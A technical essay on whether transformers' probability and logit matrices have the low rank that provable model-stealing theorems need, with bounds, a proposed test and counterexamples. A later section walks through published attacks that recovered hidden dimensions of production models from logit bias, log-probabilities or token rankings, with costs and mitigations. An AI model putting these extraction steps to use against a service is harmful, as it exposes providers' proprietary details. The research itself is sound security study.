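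### Every prefix or typical prefixes

The choice of prefixes can matter as much as the norm. Suppose a model behaves like the two-state hidden Markov model except in one text in a million, which begins with a special token followed by 20 random bits and a copy of them. Over all prefixes, the model's rank exceeds a million, and any rank-2 approximation has an L1 error of about 1 in some row. But averaged over the model's own texts, some rank-2 matrix has an L1 error of at most one in a million, because it can get every ordinary row right and put zeros in the others.

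A copy that ignores the special token would also satisfy the theorems' guarantee, with an error of at most one in a million, because total variation distance over whole texts gives rare texts little weight. An average over typical prefixes would therefore be a natural condition for stealing in the theorems' sense, although such a copy would still fail anyone who used the special token on purpose.

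Liu and Moitra's proof requires more than that. It measures each row's error in L1. Some parts of the proof use only typical prefixes. For instance, the spanner has to reproduce the rows of nearly all prefixes sampled from the model, and the proof counts the exceptions toward the chance of failure. But the learner also queries joined texts that the model would almost never write, so the proof relies on a condition called conditional closeness, under which two models have nearly the same next-token distribution after every prefix, however unlikely.

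The lemma that builds the spanner requires the learner's estimated distribution to be conditionally close to some rank-S distribution. The same proof could therefore cover a transformer that is only conditionally close to a low-rank model, provided the distance is extremely small. The rank-2 approximation in the special-token example does not meet this condition.

### The average that the logit theorem uses

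Logits don't shrink as the continuation grows, as the probabilities of continuations do, because each logit concerns a single next token. If no logit is off by more than 0.01, each next-token probability after softmax is off by at most about 2%. The largest-entry measure is therefore very strict for the extended logit matrix, although it is nearly meaningless for long continuations in the probability matrix.

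In October 2025 Golowich and colleagues left open which kinds of approximation both describe real models accurately and suffice for a proof. In December Golowich and colleagues proposed bounding the average error instead of the maximum, arguing that this describes real models better. Under their definition, a model has ε-approximate logit rank d if, at every cut, some matrix of rank d differs from the model's logits by at most ε on average. The average is over prefixes sampled from the model, with the last token replaced by a uniformly random one, and over continuations sampled independently of the prefix. The next token, whose logit is being approximated, is also uniformly random. Their full proof also requires the low-rank matrix to be a product of two matrices with bounded rows and columns.

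When the next token is chosen uniformly, the average logit error can be small even if the predictions are poor. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, perhaps 100 are plausible at a given point. If the logits of those 100 are each wrong by 5 and all the others are exact, the average error is only 0.005. Yet an error of 5 in one logit changes that token's odds by a factor of about 150. This helps to explain why the error bound in their theorem also depends on the size of the vocabulary.

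The October paper also uses the average KL divergence between the true next-token distributions and those that the low-rank matrix produces. This measure gives most of the weight to plausible tokens, so it better reflects the errors a user of the copy would notice. But the December theorem assumes a small average logit error, which a small average KL divergence does not guarantee.

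## Testing the matrix of probabilities

Golowich and colleagues reject the low-rank assumption for probabilities in a short passage of their December 2025 paper. They argue that if we sample n prefixes, the distributions over continuations are "essentially disjoint" for any reasonable n, so the rows of the probability matrix must be linearly independent. They say this is easy to verify by experiment but report no measurements.

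If the rows were exactly disjoint, the 1 − r/n bound from the previous section would settle the question. But if they are only "essentially" disjoint, the overlap has to be measured, because tiny overlaps between thousands of rows can add up to a lot. Anyone can do this with an openly released model.

### How small differences add up along a text

Two prefixes can lead to similar predictions at each token and still have almost disjoint continuations. The Bhattacharyya coefficient shows why. For two distributions P and Q over the next token o, it is

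BC(P, Q) = Σₒ √(P(o) × Q(o)).

The Bhattacharyya coefficient of P and Q is the sum over tokens of the square root of the product of their two probabilities. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no token. The overlap of P and Q, which is 1 minus their total variation distance, is the sum over tokens of the smaller probability. The smaller of two probabilities never exceeds the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most the coefficient.

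The coefficient also shrinks as the continuations get longer if c < 1. If the next-token distributions after hx and h′x have a coefficient of at most c for every text x, then the distributions over k-token continuations of h and h′ have a coefficient of at most cᵏ. To show this, we group the continuations by their first k − 1 tokens. Summing over the last token contributes a factor of at most c in every group, and repeating this for each earlier token gives the bound.

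With c = 0.9 and 50 tokens, the limit on the overlap is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the total variation distance is at least about 0.995. We get a coefficient of 0.9 if one prefix makes two tokens equally likely and the other gives them 11% and 89%, which is not an extreme difference. The "cat, dog, newt" distributions from the first section are much closer, with a coefficient of 0.989. If that difference persisted, the limit would still be 0.56 after 50 tokens, but only 0.003 after 500.

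But a bound on rank needs a far smaller overlap. For 1,000 prefixes and e = 0.005, the previous section's bound of 1 − r/n − 2(n − 1)e is negative, and so useless. At 100 tokens, e falls to 0.00003 and the bound for rank 100 is 0.85. Each tenfold increase in the number of prefixes then requires about 22 more tokens.

### The fading influence of the prefix

The constant 0.9 is the weak point in this calculation. When we compare two prefixes on the same continuation, the two contexts share more text with each token. After 50 tokens, the prefix may have little effect on the model's predictions.

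Suppose the coefficient is 0.9 at the first token and its shortfall from 1 halves every ten tokens. The product then levels off at about 0.22 as the continuation gets longer. The two rows would overlap by at least 0.02 and possibly as much as 0.22, so the argument that they are disjoint would fail.

Transformers don't have a fixed rate of forgetting. They can look back at the whole prefix, so a name or a number there can matter hundreds of tokens later. Still, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, expect the first few tokens to depend most on the prefix, and use this to explain why their method helps most on short continuations. A test should therefore measure the difference at each token instead of extrapolating from the first few. *POSIX* (2024), which measures how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a prompt,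 divides log-likelihood ratios by response length to allow for responses of different lengths. A test of the matrix should report the total as well as any per-token average, because the overlap depends on the total.

Very short continuations cause the opposite problem. With one-token continuations, the rank can't exceed the vocabulary size, which is 50,257 for GPT-2. With two tokens, that limit rises to about 2.5 billion. One-token continuations also make the rows overlap more, since many unrelated prefixes make "the" a likely next token.

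### Distances that researchers have published

The most useful published numbers come from *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023), which measures how alike a model behaves under two prompts using the KL divergence between the distributions of whole responses. An exact calculation would involve every possible text, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes. Melamed and colleagues instead sampled responses to one prompt, computed the log-probability of each response under both prompts, and averaged the differences.

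They did this with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They also gave GPT-4 the responses to a prompt and asked it to guess the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The divergence between the two prompts was 16.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so a typical response to the original prompt was about ten million times more likely under that prompt than under the guess. The divergences in the five examples they print range from 12.9 to 19.4 nats.

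These numbers support the claim of Golowich and colleagues, because the prompts are close paraphrases and two prefixes sampled at random usually have much less in common. They don't prove it, because a minority of responses that are nearly impossible under the other prompt can make the KL divergence large. If a fifth of the responses were 80 nats less likely under the second prompt and the rest were hardly affected, the KL divergence would be about 16, but the total variation distance would be only 0.2.

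A small enough spread in the log-ratios rules this out. For one pair of prompts, about the problems AI could cause, Melamed and colleagues report a mean of 14.0 ± 0.5. If the 0.5 is a standard error over 100 responses, the standard deviation is 5. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most 17% of responses then have a log-ratio below 3, so the total variation distance is at least 0.79.

Melamed and colleagues also found prompts with closer rows. They used an optimiser to search for strings of tokens that reproduce the behaviour of a given prompt. In the same five examples, it found gibberish strings with divergences between 1.6 and 4.4. At 1.6, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.89, so the two rows overlap by at least a tenth. In these examples, it took a deliberate search to find overlapping rows.

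### Running the test

A direct test needs only a model whose token probabilities we can read.

1. Sample n prefixes of the same length from ordinary text. After each prefix, sample m continuations of k tokens from the model's own distribution, without dropping unlikely tokens.
2. Compute the log-probability of every continuation after every prefix, including the prefixes it did not come from. With n = 1,000, m = 10 and k = 100, this takes ten million log-probabilities, or a billion token predictions.
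3. Estimate the distance between each pair of prefixes h and h′. For a continuation f sampled after h, take 1 − Pr(f | h′)/Pr(f | h), or zero if this is negative. The average over f is exactly the total variation distance. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a few odd texts can't dominate it as they can the KL divergence, and 100 samples give a standard error of at most 0.05.
4. Assign every continuation to the prefix that makes it most likely, and put the share of wrong assignments, q, into the previous section's bound, 1 − r/n − 2q.
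5. Repeat for several values of k and n, and plot q against both.

If 200 of the 10,000 continuations are matched to the wrong prefix, q is 0.02 and the bound for rank 100 is 0.86. Stopping at 100 tokens is safe, because longer continuations cannot reduce the distance between two rows.

The test's main limitation is that it cannot rule out ranks of n or more. To rule out rank 100,000, we need more than 100,000 prefixes, and the table of log-probabilities grows with the square of n. But the proof works for any rule that assigns continuations to prefixes, so we can use a fast text search to shortlist 50 candidate prefixes per continuation and score only those. A poor shortlist raises q, which weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

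### Hidden Markov models distilled from transformers

Some researchers have tried to build low-rank copies of transformers for a purpose unrelated to stealing. Suppose we want a model to write a sentence containing the word "winter". At each token, we need the probability that the rest of the sentence will include it, which is a sum over exponentially many continuations. We can compute this sum efficiently for a hidden Markov model, but not for a transformer. The researchers therefore train a hidden Markov model on text sampled from the transformer and use it to estimate how likely each next token is to lead to the required word.

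*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as GeLaTo. The teacher was GPT2-large, fine-tuned on short everyday sentences, and the hidden Markov model had 4,096 states. Training took 40 rounds, each on 200,000 newly sampled texts of 32 tokens. The model in *Norm-Q* (2025) has the same number of states and 223 million parameters, while its teacher has 774 million. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) applied a successor, Ctrl-G, to the seven-billion-parameter TULU2-7B. Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model has 32,768 states and about two billion parameters, and was trained on five million samples. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses the same kind of distillation to steer GPT2-large and Google's Gemma 2B away from toxic text.

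A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S, so these models are attempts to approximate a transformer at rank 4,096 and rank 32,768. They work well for control, with every GeLaTo and Ctrl-G output on the sentence-writing benchmark containing the required words. But the system generates text by multiplying the transformer's next-token probabilities by the hidden Markov model's estimate that the constraint will hold, so fluent output is no evidence that the hidden Markov model could write it alone.

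Yidou-Weng and colleagues distilled a hidden Markov model from GPT-2 Large and gave it the prefix "they fired the coach after just one". Changing "coach" to "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely as the next token, but it barely changed the model's prediction. Steering with such a model can still succeed. In their detoxification experiment, a standard hidden Markov model lowered the average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.016, and their more accurate model lowered it to 0.015.

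The more accurate model keeps the hidden Markov model for the continuation but uses the transformer to compute the probability of each hidden state from the prefix. With the same number of states, its perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) is 10 to 15% lower than the standard model's. Its perplexity on the next token alone is 60% lower.

This improvement shows that the rank was not the only problem. The row for a prefix is still a mixture of the same S rows, one per hidden state, so the improved model's matrix also has rank at most S at each cut. The standard model did worse because it inferred the hidden state badly. (The improved model's predictions at neighbouring cuts need not agree with each other, so it may not be a rank-S distribution in Liu and Moitra's sense, but each of its matrices is a legitimate low-rank approximation.)

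There are other reasons not to blame the whole gap on low rank:

- Training a hidden Markov model is difficult. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that the result is sensitive to the settings of the optimiser.
- The number of states is limited by computing power. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, worked on a family of models that includes hidden Markov models. They replaced large tables of weights with structured ones that need far fewer parameters, which allowed much larger models. On LM1B, a standard collection of news sentences, these gave the best fit so far among models that allow exact calculations of this kind. That concerns the fit to human text and not to a teacher, but it suggests that smaller models fall short of what the family can do.
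- These models use the same transition and emission probabilities at every position in the text. A rank-S distribution may behave differently at each position, and it may combine rows with negative coefficients, which no hidden Markov model can do.

The gap between a distilled model and its teacher is therefore only an upper bound on the error of the best rank-S model. We estimate this gap, as a KL divergence, by sampling texts from the teacher and subtracting the student's average log-probability from the teacher's. Comparisons between two students, like the 10 to 15% above, don't measure it.

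### A lower limit that covers every low-rank model

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information a hidden Markov model can carry from a prefix to its continuation. The continuation depends on the prefix only through the hidden state, so the mutual information between them (how much knowing one tells us about the other) is at most ln S, where S is the number of hidden states. For 32,768 states, that is 10.4 nats.

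We can use the spanner from Liu and Moitra's proof to extend this to all rank-S models, and to models that only approximate the transformer. Let P be the transformer and Q any rank-S model.

1. Some S of Q's rows span the others with coefficients between −1 and 1. Every entry of Q is therefore at most the sum of the S spanning entries in its column, which is S times their average. Call the row of averages M. It is itself a probability distribution.
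2. Since Q(f | h) ≤ S × M(f), the KL divergence from P's row to Q's row is at least the divergence from P's row to M, minus ln S.
3. Averaged over prefixes, the divergence from P's rows to any single distribution is at least the mutual information I between prefix and continuation under P.

The average KL divergence from the transformer to any rank-S model is at least I − ln S. For the sampled prefixes, I can be computed from the test's existing table of log-probabilities. It is the average, over continuations, of the logarithm of each continuation's probability after its own prefix divided by its average probability after all n prefixes. I can't exceed ln n, and it reaches ln n when the rows are disjoint.

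This limit also affects how to interpret likelihood gaps. Suppose a million equally likely prefixes have disjoint 50-token continuations. A rank-32,768 model then has an average KL divergence of at least ln(1,000,000/32,768), or 3.4 nats. Spread over 50 tokens, this adds only 7% to the perplexity. In the copying model from the previous section, a low-rank model can come this close by dividing the prefixes into 32,768 groups and treating each group as one prefix, but its average total variation distance from the original would be 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. A copy can therefore have a perplexity close to the original's and still fall far short of the stealing theorems' guarantee.

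### Transformers that should pass

To check that the test can detect low rank, we need to run it on a transformer that should have low rank. We can get one by training on text from a small hidden Markov model, because a perfectly trained network would have the same low-rank probability matrix as its data.

Such networks do seem to learn the right structure. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained on data from Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states. An ideal observer of this process would track the probability of each state, like the "chance of state 1" in our two-state example. These probabilities, called the belief state, form a fractal pattern in a triangle. A linear projection of the network's internal activations showed almost the same pattern. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer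 representations* (2025) explains how attention could build this pattern. It also explains why to expect the pattern, because a network that predicts each next token as well as possible must represent the distribution over the entire future. That distribution is a row of the probability matrix, and for a hidden Markov model it is a linear function of the belief state.

Reading belief states from the activations gives only indirect evidence about rank. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that belief states are also linearly readable in large pre-trained models that see hidden Markov data in their prompts. But it also reports that, in some settings of three families of hidden Markov models, including Mess3, the true model's belief states were no easier to read than those of a simpler baseline. The control should therefore use the same table of output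 probabilities as the main test.

We can use the two-state model in the first section to work out what the test should show. For its four two-token prefixes, the largest entries in the four columns are 0.344, 0.240, 0.240 and 0.344. The best guess of the prefix is right 29% of the time, barely better than chance, so q is 0.71. The lower bound is then negative for every r, as it should be. A singular value decomposition of the trained network's table should show two large singular values and a remainder that shrinks with more training. If the remainder stays large, the cause is the training or the sampling, and a similar remainder in a commercial-scale model would prove little.

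Pre-trained models do not pass this test in the same way, even on hidden Markov data. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) describes experiments in which models saw 4 to 2,048 observations from a hidden Markov model and had to predict the next one. With enough context, they often matched the accuracy of the Viterbi algorithm, which was given the true parameters and finds the most likely sequence of hidden states. The rows for prompts from one process are then close to low rank. But the same network can do this for many processes, and its matrix includes rows for all of them.

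Coin flips show how learning a process from the prompt raises the rank. Suppose each prompt contains many flips of a biased coin, with a different bias in each prompt. A model that has learned the probability p of heads assigns probability pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ to a continuation with j heads in k flips. The rows for k + 1 different biases are linearly independent, so the rank is at least k + 1, even though each coin alone is a hidden Markov model with one state, the simplest possible kind. Rank k + 1 is harmless in itself, but richer families of processes can add far more.

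### Short continuations and narrow domains

Someone stealing a model might only need the copy to supply the next word, or a yes or no, rather than long, open-ended text. With two possible answers, the matrix has two columns, so its rank can't exceed 2.

This low rank is of little use. It implies that the row for any new prefix is a combination of two known rows, but it doesn't determine which combination. Liu and Moitra's copy uses Bayes' rule to get the combination from the previous cut. One-token predictions therefore depend on two-token continuations at the cut before, three-token continuations at the cut before that, and so on back to the start of the text. The algorithm needs low rank over long continuations even to predict one token. The distilled models aren't reassuring either, since the standard hidden Markov model fell furthest behind the improved one on next-token prediction.

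A better reply is to restrict the subject matter. The number of prefixes that can be distinguished by their continuations may be far smaller for a model that only discusses train times than for one that discusses everything. GeLaTo's teacher wrote only short everyday sentences, and a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states was enough to steer it. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) extends this approach to mathematical reasoning, distilling a hidden Markov model from a transformer once and reusing it throughout the transformer's later training. In both systems the transformer still writes the text, so neither shows whether a low-rank model could replace it, even within its domain. Running the test above on prefixes sampled from that domain would show this.

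I expect many narrow domains to fail the test anyway, because of copying. Suppose a shop's chatbot repeats the customer's eight-digit order number at the start of its reply. There are 100 million such numbers, and prompts that differ only in the number have disjoint continuations. Any matrix of rank one million has an average L1 error of at least 0.99 on the rows for those prompts. An attacker could replace the number with a placeholder and model the rest of the conversation, which might well have low rank. But the full model would also need a rule for copying the number back in, so it would not be low rank, and Liu and Moitra's theorem does not cover it.

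## Why the softmax bottleneck does not settle the matter

The next-token logits of a standard transformer always form a low-rank matrix, whatever text the model trained on, but its next-token probabilities need not. The earlier layers compute a hidden vector from the text so far, and the last layer multiplies that vector by a fixed weight matrix with one row per vocabulary token to get the logits. If the hidden vector has d entries and the vocabulary has O tokens, the logits after N prefixes are the product of an N-by-d matrix and a d-by-O matrix, so their rank is at most d. With d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 4% of the largest possible rank.

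In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit and regarded it as a defect. They worked with recurrent networks, the standard language models before transformers, and suspected that natural language needs a much higher rank. To test this, they replaced the output softmax with a weighted average of 15 softmaxes. On a standard collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000, the log-probabilities had rank 400 for the ordinary network, exactly its hidden dimension, and 9,981 for the modified one. Perplexity fell from 58.8 to 56.0. The output layer, rather than English itself, had therefore limited the rank to 400.

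Converting logits to log-probabilities barely affects the rank bound. Log-probabilities differ from logits by one constant per row, and Yang and colleagues prove that such shifts change the rank by at most 1. Centring removes these constants and, because it is a linear operation, cannot raise the rank of the logits. Anyone who can see the log-probabilities of all tokens can therefore centre them to recover a matrix of rank at most d.

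### What softmax does to the bound

Since softmax can raise the rank, as in the first section's example, the bound doesn't carry over to probabilities. They can even be far from every low-rank matrix. Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 2 and four tokens, whose weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Four prefixes have hidden vectors equal to 5 times these weights:

| Prefix | Logits | Probabilities |
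|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0, −5, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.000, 0.007 |
| 2 | 0, 5, 0, −5 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007, 0.000 |
| 3 | −5, 0, 5, 0 | 0.000, 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 |
| 4 | 0, −5, 0, 5 | 0.007, 0.000, 0.007, 0.987 |

The third row of logits is the negative of the first, and the fourth is the negative of the second, so the logits have rank 2. The probabilities have rank 4 and are nearly the identity matrix. With q = 0.013, the bound 1 − r/n − 2q implies that any rank-2 approximation has an average L1 error of at least 0.47.

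The same thing happens at a realistic size. The copying model assigns each of 100,000 tokens a random list of 185 signs, such that the entrywise products of any two different lists average at most 0.5. We use these lists as the output weights, and for each token we take a prefix whose hidden vector is 40/185 times the token's list. The matching token then has a logit of 40, and every other token has a logit of at most 20. After softmax, the other tokens have a total probability of at most 100,000 × e⁻²⁰, or about 0.0002. So a model with hidden dimension 185 can produce a next-token probability matrix that is almost exactly the 100,000-row identity, and any rank-185 approximation to that matrix has an L1 error of at least 0.998, averaged over rows.

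*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that a model's next-token probabilities lie in a d-dimensional space, but only under a special kind of addition that multiplies two distributions entry by entry and rescales the result to sum to one. Liu and Moitra's algorithm combines rows by ordinary addition, so the theorem does not establish the low rank that the algorithm needs.

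### Reading the hidden dimension from outside

The bottleneck has one well-tested use for model stealing, which is to reveal the hidden dimension of a model whose owner keeps it secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this in three steps:

1. Send the model more random prefixes than its hidden dimension could plausibly be, and record the logits after each one.
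2. Stack the logits into a matrix and compute its singular values.
3. Find the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. The position of this drop is the estimate of d.

Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, illustrates the method. With 1,024 or 1,536 prefixes, every singular value was substantial. Beyond 2,048 prefixes, the number of substantial singular values stopped growing.

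Commercial services did not return logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a "bias" to the logits of chosen tokens, which was enough to recover differences between logits. If the user adds the same large bias to four tokens, they join the token that is normally most likely in the top five. Softmax subtracts the same constant from all five logits, so subtracting that token's log-probability and the bias from a biased token's log-probability gives the difference between their original logits. Each query therefore yields four of these differences. The attacker doesn't need the whole vocabulary, because slightly more than d tokens are enough to find d.

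| Model | Hidden dimension | Estimate from the drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 |

OpenAI had not published the last three sizes but confirmed them to Carlini and colleagues. Finding them cost one or two dollars per model. The attack also found the sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those too but asked the researchers not to publish them.

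Finlayson and colleagues worked on the same idea independently and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions for less than $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. But they guessed a hidden dimension of 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the excess.

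OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to Carlini and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. An attacker can still find logits without log-probabilities by raising a token's bias until the model picks that token, but the best version of this attack needs about 3.7 queries per logit instead of a quarter of a query. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025).

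That paper repeats the 2024 sizes for OpenAI's models and adds no new ones. It is about a finer constraint on the same logits. Nearly all transformers rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the logits lie on the surface of an ellipsoid inside the d-dimensional space. Locating the ellipsoid takes far more data than finding d. It would take about 1.2 million logit vectors and $1,056 for babbage-002, and over $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model at gpt-4-turbo's prices.

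*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can find d using only the order in which a model ranks its vocabulary, from most to least likely. The researchers replaced each logit with its position in the ranking, centred the positions, and found a sharp drop in the singular values after the d-th. On Pythia 70M and Olmo 3 8B, they also recovered an approximation to the last layer. Hiding the probabilities is therefore not enough to keep d secret, but a service can block the attack by returning only the top few hundred or few thousand tokens of each ranking.

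Rankings keep the drop that probabilities can lose because ranking distorts the logits less than softmax does. If the logits of two tokens follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, their rankings have correlation (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2), which is close to 0.95ρ when ρ is small. Ranking therefore leaves the pattern of correlations nearly intact. Softmax takes exponentials, so a few likely tokens dominate each row and the others shrink to almost nothing.

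### What blurs the drop

In exact arithmetic, every singular value after the d-th would be zero. Rounding makes them small but positive, so anyone estimating d has to choose a cut-off. The estimate of d for GPT-2 Small was 757 instead of 768 because its smallest dozen or so singular values are much smaller than the others and were lost in rounding error at low precision. Carlini and colleagues recovered them using 64-bit numbers. Storing the weights at lower precision did less harm, as the drop for LLaMA 7B looked the same at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

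Random errors in the logits also set a floor below which genuine singular values are hard to detect, and missing them makes the estimated rank too small. If each entry of a matrix of 5,000 prefixes and 100,000 tokens has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the errors alone contribute singular values between about σ × (316 − 71) and σ × (316 + 71), where 316 and 71 are the square roots of the two dimensions. Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places gives σ = 0.003, so the floor is about 1. A provider can add such noise on purpose, though this somewhat reduces the quality of the outputs.

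Corrupted outputs raise the estimated dimension, because each bad row adds a direction of its own. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's service gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They told the versions apart by the gap between the two most likely tokens and combined only answers from the same version. A provider can also fake a larger dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding weights to the last layer and feeding them random noise.

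The rank bound does not hold for models that cap their logits. Google's Gemma 2 models replace each final logit x with 30 × tanh(x/30), so a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 20 becomes 17.5. Pythia, Llama and OLMo have no such cap. Because the cap shrinks large logits proportionally more than small ones, the capped matrix is no longer a product of hidden vectors and weights, and its rank can exceed d. A tester with the raw outputs can undo the cap by inverting the formula, but one who sees only log-probabilities must first work out the constant that softmax removed from each row.

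A shift of exactly one in the estimated hidden dimension can show which normalization step a model uses. Some models use LayerNorm, a rescaling step that confines the hidden vector to d − 1 dimensions plus a fixed offset. Subtracting the average logit vector from every row removes the offset, so the drop in singular values moves one place earlier. With the alternative, RMSNorm, the drop stays where it was. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to infer that ada and babbage use LayerNorm.

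### From one token to longer continuations

Knowing the hidden dimension d exactly gives an attacker only limited help. Once the attacker has d independent rows of logits, d entries of any new row determine the rest of it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this would reduce the number of queries needed for a full row from gpt-3.5-turbo from 25,000 to about 800. But the attacker still has to query each new prefix, whereas the stealing theorems would let the attacker predict what the model does after prefixes that nobody has queried.

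Provable model stealing requires low rank in the extended logit matrix, which has a row for each prefix and a column for each pair of continuation and next token. The matrix consists of side-by-side blocks, one for each continuation f. The block for f contains the next-token logits after each prefix followed by f, so its rank is at most d, the model's hidden dimension. But the blocks' ranks can add up, so the only general bound for m continuations is m × d. With d = 4,096 and 10,000 prefixes, three continuations are enough for this bound to exceed the number of rows.

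The ranks add up when different blocks need different coefficients. Suppose one prefix's next-token row is the average of the rows for two others. If we append the same ten tokens to all three prefixes, the relation may no longer hold, because the network recomputes the hidden vector from the whole text. The extended matrix has low rank only if the same coefficients work for every continuation.

In an appendix to their October 2025 paper, Golowich and colleagues show that the next-token rank gives no useful bound on the rank of the extended matrix. Their example is a model with next-token logit rank 1, so every row of logits is a multiple of one fixed vector, and the multiple can be any function of the text. If each text of t tokens is split in half, the extended matrix contains a table of these multiples, with a row for each first half and a column for each second half. The entries can be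 any numbers, so for a vocabulary of 100,000 and texts of four tokens, the table has ten billion rows and columns, and its rank can be ten billion.

### A table of parities

A simple rule can produce such a table. Suppose a model generates n random bits, h, then n more random bits, f, and then one last bit. The last bit depends on the number of positions where h and f both have a 1. If that number is even, the logit is +1 for the token 1 and −1 for the token 0. If it is odd, the signs are reversed. Either way, the more likely bit has a probability of 0.88.

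The last layer of this model needs only one hidden number, which is 0 while the model writes the first 2n bits and +1 or −1 before the last bit. The output weights are +1 for the token 1 and −1 for the token 0. Every row of next-token logits is therefore a multiple of (−1, 1), so the logit matrix has rank 1. A transformer would need more dimensions in its earlier layers to do the counting, but its logits would still have rank 1.

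If we cut the text after h, the extended logit matrix contains the following table for n = 2. Each entry is the logit of the token 1 after h and f:

| h | f = 00 | f = 01 | f = 10 | f = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two rows agree in two columns and disagree in the other two, so they are orthogonal. The same holds for every n, because the rows for two different prefixes disagree exactly when f has an odd number of 1s among the positions where the prefixes differ, which is true for half of all f. The table is therefore a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, which Malykhin's theorem covers. The columns for the token 0 are the same with the signs reversed, and the columns for shorter continuations are all zero, so neither changes the rank or the relative errors below.

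The table has 2ⁿ orthogonal rows, each of length √2ⁿ, so it has 2ⁿ singular values and all of them equal √2ⁿ. The best rank-r approximation drops 2ⁿ − r of them, so its Frobenius error, as a share of the table's own norm, is

√(1 − r/2ⁿ).

For n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 rows. An approximation of rank 100,000 has a relative error of 0.95, and one with half the full rank has an error of 0.71. Reducing the error to 0.1 requires 99% of the full rank. The table's singular values do not drop at any point, whereas those of the next-token matrix drop right after the first.

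Noisy parity has logit rank 2 because its secret positions are the same for every text. Here the prefix chooses the positions, so the model must be able to apply any of 2ⁿ rules.

Parity tables are easier to approximate under average absolute error, which the December 2025 theorem from Golowich and colleagues uses. Malykhin's approximations need a rank of only 2ⁿ raised to a power slightly below 1, so the parity table is not the worst case for this measure.

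Random signs are harder to approximate at low rank than parities. Suppose the model's hidden number before the last bit is +1 or −1 according to a random table of N prefixes by N continuations. The next-token rank is still 1. By a theorem of Hugh Warren, matrices of rank r can produce at most (4eN/r)^(2Nr) sign patterns. There are 2^(N²) possible tables, so for large N and nearly every table, every matrix of rank below 3% of N gets at least a tenth of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign means an error of at least 1, so the average absolute error is at least 0.1. A network would need an enormous number of parameters to store a large random table, whereas a small one can compute parities. But both examples obey the softmax bottleneck, so the bottleneck cannot rule out either.

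A different architecture would guarantee low rank over sequences. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank at most d exactly when we can write it as a time-varying input-switched affine network, a kind of recurrent network. This network has a hidden vector of length d. At each step it multiplies the vector by one matrix to get the logits, draws a token, and then multiplies the vector by another matrix, which depends only on the token and the position, to get the next hidden vector. For any continuation, the later logits are a linear function of the hidden vector at the end of the prefix, so d numbers per prefix are enough.

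Unlike the linear network, a transformer computes its hidden vector afresh for each token, using attention over the entire text and several non-linear steps. A particular transformer may still behave almost like the linear network, but only as a result of training. Golowich and colleagues found approximate low rank over sequences in trained models but not in a version of OLMo-1b with its initial random weights, although the same bound applies to the next-token logits of both. We therefore have to measure whether a given model has low rank over sequences.

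## Measuring the logit matrix over longer sequences

The extended logit matrix has one block of next-token logits for each continuation, including the empty one. A model has logit rank at most d if every choice of prefixes and continuations gives a matrix of rank at most d.

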